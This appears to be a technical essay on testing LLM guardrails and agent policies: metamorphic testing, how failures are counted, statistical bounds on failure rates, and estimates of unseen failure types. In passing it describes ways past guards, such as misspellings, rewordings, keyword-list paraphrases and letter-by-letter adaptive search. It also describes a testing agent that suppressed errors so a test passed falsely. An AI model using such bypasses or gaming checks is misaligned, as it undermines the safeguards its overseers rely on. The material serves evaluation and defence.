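Hong and colleagues found no reliable rule for 33 of the 126 requirements. Some of these concern tone, such as staying neutral with patients. Others forbid invented information or prescribe the steps of a conversation, such as asking for the customer's details before the trip details. The rest need common sense. For instance, the airline's agent must not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, which requires judging what counts as asking.

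A developer can replace such a requirement with an exact one. Hong and colleagues suggest blocking the compensation tools until the customer's reply exactly matches the word "compensation". This is easy to enforce and test, but the tools stay blocked for a customer who writes "I'd like my money back for the delay". A longer keyword list reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. *PolicyGuard* (2026) criticises a published airline policy because paraphrases defeat its keyword lists. A rule that depends on a customer's wording is in effect a small text classifier, so testers should also give it paraphrases and harmless look-alikes.

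In Microsoft's second bank test, some users pressed the agent to act by claiming authority that nobody had verified, and no data field distinguished their requests from legitimate ones. On 120 new cases, a classifier and a stronger written instruction each stopped all the improper actions. But the agent mishandled 27% of the legitimate requests with the classifier, the same share as before Microsoft added it, and 47% with the instruction.

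### Tests from developers' published claims

Developers also publish statements about how their models behave, and Moshood and colleagues treated these as requirements. They used a program to extract 178 candidate statements from the system cards (safety reports) of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, covering self-harm, violent or otherwise harmful content, and bias. Three researchers then decided by majority which statements were real claims, which claims a prompt could test, and which prompts to use for each claim from SORRY-Bench, an existing collection of harmful requests.

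| Claims | Number |
|---|---|
| Safety claims in the two reports | 56 |
| A prompt could test the claim | 29 |
| Complying with a harmful request would contradict it | 11 |
| At least one benchmark prompt also tests it | 9 |
| At least one confirmed failure contradicts it | 6 |

The third row matters because claims have different expected outcomes. One claim is that a model will occasionally comply with extreme misuse attempts, so a harmful answer would be evidence for it. The benchmark had no suitable prompt for 12 of the 29 testable claims, so even a perfect score would have provided no evidence about them.

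Both models did well on the unaltered prompts, with Claude refusing 94 of 97 and GPT-5.5 refusing 93. Altered versions produced confirmed failures in 11 of the 167 cases where a model had refused the original prompt. The benchmark had missed these failures, but finding them took 3,672 queries and a human review of 312 apparent failures, most of which were false alarms. In a sample of all the altered prompts, 89% had kept their harmful intent, compared with 28% of those that seemed to cause a failure.

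The 11 failures in 167 cases contradicted six of the nine claims. The proportion of claims is higher because one failure can contradict several claims, and a single counterexample is enough to refute a claim that something never happens. Some of the contradictions depend on interpretation. In a passage about a question-answering test for bias, Anthropic's report says that Claude doesn't produce "unfair or stereotyped outputs". Moshood and colleagues read this as a general claim and counted an answer listing ethnic slurs against it. The answer is clearly a failure, but it is less clear that Anthropic had promised anything about such requests. The researchers agreed only moderately on when refusal should be the expected outcome.

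### Properties written by a model

A language model can also propose the properties to test. The best evidence so far is the agent that found the NumPy bug, described in *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (2025). Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues ran it with Claude Opus 4.1 on 933 modules from 100 Python packages and told it to test only properties that were stated explicitly, for example in the code's documentation. Its 984 bug reports cost an average of $5.56 each.

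Two of the researchers reviewed 50 reports, randomly sampled from the 80% that a model had scored highest. They judged 56% valid (95% confidence interval 42% to 70%), but only 32% both valid and worth reporting. They often disagreed before discussing the reports, with an agreement score of 0.31, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A model then ranked all the reports using a better scoring guide, and 18 of the 21 with full marks were valid.

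Models can therefore propose useful properties, at least for ordinary software, the only kind this study tested. One such property was that splitting a dictionary into chunks and rejoining them should return the original. Redaction filters and policy engines have properties of this kind, but a guard model's documentation rarely includes anything so exact. The study counted the bugs that the agent reported, so it can't show how many useful properties the agent missed. A generated test can also pass for the wrong reason. Maaz and colleagues describe one that passed because the agent had wrapped it in code that suppressed errors. The agent noticed the mistake on review, removed the wrapper and found a real bug.

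### Who checks the translation

A formal rule can look right and still differ from the sentence it came from. Kamath and colleagues start from the requirement that a refund must go to the original payment method or to an existing gift card in the customer's account. Their rule accepts the original method or any payment ID that contains "gift_card". It doesn't check who owns the card, so a refund could go to a stranger's card unless the refund tool checks. Tests generated from the rule would miss this difference, but a test written from the original sentence, using somebody else's gift card, would reveal it.

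*AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) makes this kind of review easier by dividing it into small pieces. A model turns each sentence of the requirements into a short condition, and a reviewer, who can be a person or another model, compares the condition with its sentence. A program combines the approved conditions into a lower limit (the requests that the final policy must allow) and an upper limit (the most that it may allow). A model then writes the policy, and a solver either proves that it stays within these limits or returns a counterexample.

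On 200 cases with a known correct policy, *AutoCedar* produced an equivalent policy in 178, compared with 132 when the same model wrote the policy directly. It returned a policy in 197 cases, so 19 policies passed the solver's check but still allowed the wrong set of requests. The approved conditions for those 19 must have been wrong or incomplete.

In an example from Vatsa and colleagues, a musician wants only her own band members to be able to download her new album. If the reviewer approves a data format that gives each user only a role, such as "band member", members of any band can download the album. Later checks can't detect the mistake because they all use the same format.

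## What generated tests add to labelled tests, and how to count failures

The largest direct comparison of generated and labelled tests covers general language tasks, not guardrails. It is part of the 560,000-test study by Cho and colleagues, who collected 191 metamorphic relations from 44 of the 1,024 papers they searched. They used 36 of these relations to test three models, with 1,000 labelled examples for each of four tasks: answering questions about a passage, judging whether one sentence follows from another, rating how positive a text is, and naming the relation between two people or things.

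The overall failure rate was 18%, but it varied widely by task, model and metamorphic relation. The models failed 12% of the tests on question answering and 32% of those on naming relations. GPT-4 failed 14% of its tests and Hermes 2 failed 21%. Failure rates for individual metamorphic relations ranged from almost zero to 80%. The highest rate was for a relation that swaps two names and requires the answer to reverse, for example from "parent" to "child".

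### What the 11% counts

The examples had labels, so Cho and colleagues could check both whether the model answered the original input correctly and whether the metamorphic relation held.

| | Original answer right | Original answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Relation held | 53% | 27% |
| Relation broken | 11% | 10% |

In their introduction, they write that metamorphic testing "identifies 11% of failures missed by traditional testing", which sounds like a share of failures. It is actually a share of all 561,267 tests. In about 60,000 tests, the model answered the original correctly but broke the relation. These make up about half of the tests that broke a relation, and 23% of the tests in which either check found a problem. (The bottom row adds up to 21%, not 18%, and the paper doesn't explain the gap.)

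The table also shows that the relations missed most of the errors on the original inputs. The models got 37% of these inputs wrong, but the relation still held in nearly three-quarters of those cases, often because the model made a similar mistake on both inputs.

Even the 11% may overstate what the relations add, because the labelled test used only the original inputs. If a change preserves the meaning, the original's label also applies to the altered version. An ordinary labelled test of that version would then catch the same fault, so the gain comes from having new inputs. This is usual for guardrails, since testers normally start from prompts they know to be harmful. Relations add more when nobody has labelled the originals, as with the 54,179 replies in the study of retrieved documents by She and colleagues.

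### False alarms

*LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) reports a hand check of 967 failures (937 according to its introduction), three for each combination of model, task and relation where possible. Overall, 62% of these failures were real faults, but the share of false alarms ranged from 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and the task. If the 62% also applies to the 11% of tests above, about 7% of all tests revealed a real fault that the labelled originals had missed.

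The most common cause of false alarms was a bad change to the input. For example, a relation about spelling turned "capital" into "apitpul" in a question about the capital of Chile. Others arose when a program compared the answers. In question answering, 31% of false alarms occurred because the program treated "unknown" and a reply with the same meaning as different answers. Two different answers can also both be right, for example when one king is both another's son and his successor.

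A program can compare "safe" and "unsafe" exactly, so comparing a guardrail's answers is rarely a problem. Bad changes to the input can still cause false alarms, and rerunning the tests doesn't help much. When Cho and colleagues reran the failures, 46% of the false alarms caused by bad changes recurred in all ten runs, compared with only 21% of the real faults. A prompt that has lost its meaning stays that way, whereas a real fault may appear only some of the time. A tester who kept only the failures that recurred every time would discard most of the real faults. Rerunning also helped little when Moshood and colleagues tested refusals. They reran every flagged prompt four times, and about 80% of the answers again counted as compliant, although people confirmed only 6% of the flagged cases.

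It is better to remove bad variants before the test. *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026) describes a filter that accepts a variant only if it and the original imply each other. Checking one direction isn't enough, because "The nurse gave him the drug against his will" implies "The nurse gave him the drug", which leaves out the harmful part. The filter also rejects variants that read unnaturally.

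False alarms matter less when a developer runs the same tests on successive versions of a system. Terragni suggests tracking the failure rate and investigating when it changes. This works only if false alarms stay about equally common. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, explain how a comparison can go wrong. Suppose the true failure rate is α, and a judge flags a share t of the real failures and a share f of everything else. On average, the measured rate is

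tα + f(1 − α).

In their example, two systems both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on each. But the measured rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge makes different mistakes on the two systems.

When a guardrail rarely fails, most of the reported failures can be false. If α is 1%, t is 90% and f is 5%, about five in six reported failures are false.

### The missing comparison for guardrails

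No published study seems to have made the same four-way comparison for guardrails. When introducing their survey of 93 studies, Zheng and colleagues list areas where metamorphic testing has been applied, such as hallucination, fairness, dialogue and autonomous agents, but they do not list guardrails.

The closest evidence comes from tests that altered prompts with known labels. In the study by Bassani and Sanchez, misspellings got at least 19 prompts past Llama Guard 3 8B after it had blocked the originals. But the study didn't measure how many bypasses the researchers would have found by putting the same effort into writing new harmful prompts.

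A fair comparison would give two teams the same guardrail and the same number of hours. One team would write and label new prompts, while the other would write relations, run the tests and review the failures. Each team's score would be the number of distinct, confirmed bypasses it found. Review time has to count towards those hours because it can take up most of them. In the study by Moshood and colleagues, three people assessed each of the 312 flagged cases, so confirming 19 failures took at least 936 judgements.

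### Six failure rates from one test

The same test results can give very different failure rates, depending on what the tester counts. Suppose a tester alters each of 100 harmful seeds in six ways. The guard misses 20 of the original seeds. It also misses 102 of the 120 altered versions of those 20, including at least one version of each. It blocks the other 80 seeds but misses 48 of their 480 altered versions. Those 48 misses come from 24 seeds, and 18 of the 48 involve the same kind of change.

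| What the tester counts | Missed | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered versions of blocked seeds | 48 | 480 | 10% |
| Seeds in their original form | 20 | 100 | 20% |
| Blocked seeds, most effective kind of change | 18 | 80 | 22.5% |
| All altered versions | 150 | 600 | 25% |
| Blocked seeds with at least one missed version | 24 | 80 | 30% |
| All seeds with at least one missed version | 44 | 100 | 44% |

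All six rates are correct. The 10% is the chance that one randomly chosen change gets a blocked prompt through. An attacker who can try all six changes succeeds with 30% of the blocked prompts and 44% of all prompts. To show what the generated tests added, the tester should report the 24 seeds that the guard blocked in their original form but missed after a change.

Wang and colleagues calculated their error finding rates for moderation services from blocked seeds only, as in the 10% row. The "best" rows of Bassani and Sanchez correspond to the 44%, so the two studies' percentages are not directly comparable. Moshood and colleagues give enough detail to calculate more than one rate. Their 19 confirmed failures are 0.6% of the 3,417 tests in which a model had refused the original prompt. But 11 of the 167 pairs of model and seed (6.6%) had at least one failure, a rate about twelve times as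 high.

Chouldechova and colleagues found this problem in published comparisons of attacks on language models. One study reported a success rate of 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival method. Its method generated 392 answers to each request and picked the most promising, while the rival generated only one. If a request has a 1% chance of succeeding on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in 392 attempts is 98%.

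Chouldechova and colleagues also showed how often plain requests succeed when they are repeated. In another study, the best of 17 attacks on a small Llama 2 model succeeded on 88% of requests, compared with 31% for the plain requests, which got only one attempt each. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent each plain request 50 times, at a setting that made the answers more random, 83% succeeded at least once. The judges weren't identical, so the 83% and 88% are only roughly comparable. The same check is useful for any guard whose verdicts vary from run to run. A tester who reports the worst result from six altered versions of a prompt should also run the original six times.

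Published figures don't always make the unit clear. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) discusses Anthropic's report on Claude 2, an early model, which listed four harmful cases among 328 prompts, or 1.2% of prompts. Anthropic had sampled five answers to each prompt, so the rate per answer could be anywhere from 0.2%, if each case involved one harmful answer, to 1.2%, if all five were harmful. The report doesn't give the rate per answer, which would have been more useful because users receive answers.

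The seeds also have to be harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten prompts that a published collection listed as breaking OpenAI's rules on political activity. They judged that only one would clearly break the rules if answered, and that seven were borderline and two were harmless.

### What a clean run shows

Sometimes a guard passes every test. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a 95% upper bound on p:

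p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. The bound rises to about 4.7/n with one failure and about 6.3/n with two.

Kaur applies this rule to existing safety benchmarks. If a model passes all 520 prompts in AdvBench, a widely used collection, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.57%. A model with a true failure rate of 0.1% would have a 59% chance of passing all 520. Bounding the rate at 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 independent tests, far more than the benchmarks contain.

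A clean result can still be strong evidence about common failures. It is about 14 times as likely at a failure rate of 0.5% as at 1%, but only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%. Kaur also notes that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single failure. This is true at rates around 1%, partly because a single failure also favours a rate of 0.5% over 1%. A model with a 1% failure rate would be expected to fail about five of the 520 tests, and one with a 0.5% rate about three.

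The bound applies only to inputs drawn the way the generator draws them. If 90% of the generated prompts are so blunt that any guard would block them, 3,000 clean tests include only about 300 difficult ones, and the bound for those is 1%, not 0.1%. If the generator writes only in English, the tests provide no bound for Turkish. Even a small change in the source of the prompts can matter. The Granite Guardian models handled a published attack template well, but missed between 29% and 98% of the same requests after a rewording.

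The tester also has to report every run. A guard with a true failure rate of 0.1% has about a 5% chance of passing all 3,000 tests in a run. If the tester repeats the run ten times with new random prompts, the chance of at least one run with no failures is about 40%.

### Several versions of one seed

The 3/n rule assumes that the tests are independent, but 100 seeds with six versions each are not 600 independent tests. If a guard recognises a request for stolen card numbers, it will probably block all six versions, so the sixth result adds little to the first five. Failures cluster too. The 19 failures that Moshood and colleagues confirmed came from 11 pairs of model and seed. If the failures were independent and every seed had the same number of versions, they would have come from about 18 pairs.

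The usual correction is the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of versions per seed and ρ measures how closely their results agree. It is 0 if the results are unrelated and 1 if all versions of a seed always get the same result. Dividing the number of tests by the design effect gives the effective number of independent tests. The table shows what this means for 100 seeds with six versions each and no failures.

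| ρ | Design effect | Effective tests | Upper bound on failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 600 | 0.5% |
| 0.1 | 1.5 | 400 | 0.75% |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 171 | 1.75% |
| 1 | 6 | 100 | 3% |

Kaur warns that this is an approximation and recommends a beta-binomial model, which gives each seed its own failure rate. With ρ at 0.5, that model lowers the bound from 1.75% to about 1.2%. A run without failures provides no information about ρ, so unless the tester can estimate it from earlier tests, the safe choice is to count seeds and report 3%.

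Making more versions of the same seeds soon does little to tighten the bound, because the effective number of tests approaches the number of seeds divided by ρ as m grows. With 100 seeds and ρ at 0.1, it can't exceed 1,000. Tightening the bound further requires more seeds, though more versions may still reveal new ways past the guard.

If the guard does fail some tests, the tester can average the results for each seed and calculate the margin of error from the 100 averages. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which do much the same. If all the results within a cluster agree, the method treats the cluster as a single observation, and if they are unrelated, it gives the ordinary standard error. But with few clusters, it tends to make the results look too precise. *GYROval* (2026) cites a usual minimum of about 50, so a tester who generates thousands of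 prompts from ten templates may have too few clusters for the method to work.

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against the textbook formula for the margin of error, which relies on the central limit theorem, when an evaluation has fewer than a few hundred data points. If no test fails, the formula gives a margin of zero, however few tests were run.

### Failure types that nobody has seen

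Developers also want to know whether the tests have revealed every type of failure. Ecologists recording animals have a similar question: how likely is the next animal to belong to a new species? The Good–Turing estimate of this chance is the number of species seen exactly once, divided by the number of animals recorded. If 12 types of failure each occurred exactly once in 10,000 tests, the chance that the next test reveals a new type is about 12/10,000, or 0.12%.

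The estimate works because types seen once are about as rare as those the tester has just missed. Suppose type i occurs in each test with probability pᵢ. The chance that n tests all miss it is (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ, so the average chance that the next test reveals a new type is

Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ.

The chance of seeing type i exactly once in n tests is npᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. Adding these up and dividing by n gives

Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹.

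The two sums differ only by a factor of 1 − pᵢ in each term, which is close to 1 for rare types.

*STADS* (2018) applies the estimate to fuzzing, with paths through a program's code in place of species. In one example, a fuzzer ran 63.6 million inputs through an image-processing library in 12 hours, and 447 paths occurred exactly once. The estimated chance that the next input would follow a new path was therefore 7 in a million, and after 24 hours it was below 1 in a million. The fuzzer had found no crashes, and an input that caused one would have followed a new path. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that the estimate is therefore also an upper bound on the chance that the next input reveals an error.

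A guard model has no comparable paths, so the tester has to define the types, and the definition affects the estimate. Perhaps 12 types might occur only once if a type is a kind of change combined with a topic, but only two if it is just a kind of change. If every failing text is its own type and no text repeats, every failure counts as new and the estimate equals the failure rate. If there have been no failures, an estimate based only on failure types is zero, and the 3/n rule is more informative.

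The estimate also has a margin of error. Treating the 12 as a random count gives a rough range of 0.06% to 0.21%. The guaranteed margin is much wider. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a theorem that, with probability at least 1 − γ, the estimate is within

1/n + 2.42√(ln(4/γ)/n)

of the true value, whatever the types and their probabilities. For 10,000 tests and 95% confidence, this is about 5 percentage points, which swamps an estimate of 0.12%. Reducing it to 0.1 points would take about 26 million tests.

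Testers who watch the estimate and stop when it looks low enough tend to stop when chance has made it too low. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) develops a bound that stays valid even when the results so far determine when testing stops.

Many types can remain unseen even when the estimate is low. An unseen type is unlikely to have a probability above 3/10,000, or 0.03%, so a total of 0.12% suggests at least four unseen types. There could also be thousands of much rarer ones. The estimate also treats all types alike, so it doesn't measure how harmful the missing ones are.

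### Attackers who search

Both the 3/n rule and the Good–Turing estimate assume that the next input comes from the same source as the earlier ones. An attacker who learns from each attempt breaks that assumption, and even an ordinary fuzzer can break it. In another *STADS* example, the forecast after ten minutes of fuzzing was that 71.7% of the program's statements would have run by the fifteenth minute. The actual share was 83.3%, because the fuzzer had changed how it chose inputs.

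A correct upper bound on a guard's failure rate can be low even when the guard is easy to attack. Suppose a guard fails only when a prompt ends in one particular five-letter string. A generator that adds five random letters to each prompt will find the string about once in 12 million tests, so 3,000 tests will almost certainly find no failures, and the failure rate is indeed below 0.1%. But if the guard's score falls slightly with each correct letter, an attacker can find the letters one at a time, in at most 5 × 26 = 130 attempts.

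Kaur therefore counts a whole adaptive attack as one trial, however many prompts it uses. By this rule, Kanwat's search, which got past a guard on 47 of 50 items, counts as at most 50 trials. If a search fails on every one of 50 independent items, its success rate is probably below about 6%. That bound applies only to the same method with the same number of attempts, and a better attacker might succeed much more often.

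A failed attack is also weak evidence of safety unless the attack would probably have succeeded against a bad guard. In Kaur's illustration, which uses made-up rates, an attack succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones, so a failed attack is nine times as likely with a safe system as with an unsafe one. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 clean results to favour a failure rate of 0.05% over one of 0.1% by the same ratio. If the attack instead succeeded against 85% of safe systems, the ratio would fall to 1.5. A tester can measure the success rate against unsafe systems by running the attack on a guard with a known weakness, but measuring the rate against safe systems requires a guard already known to be safe, which is much harder to find.
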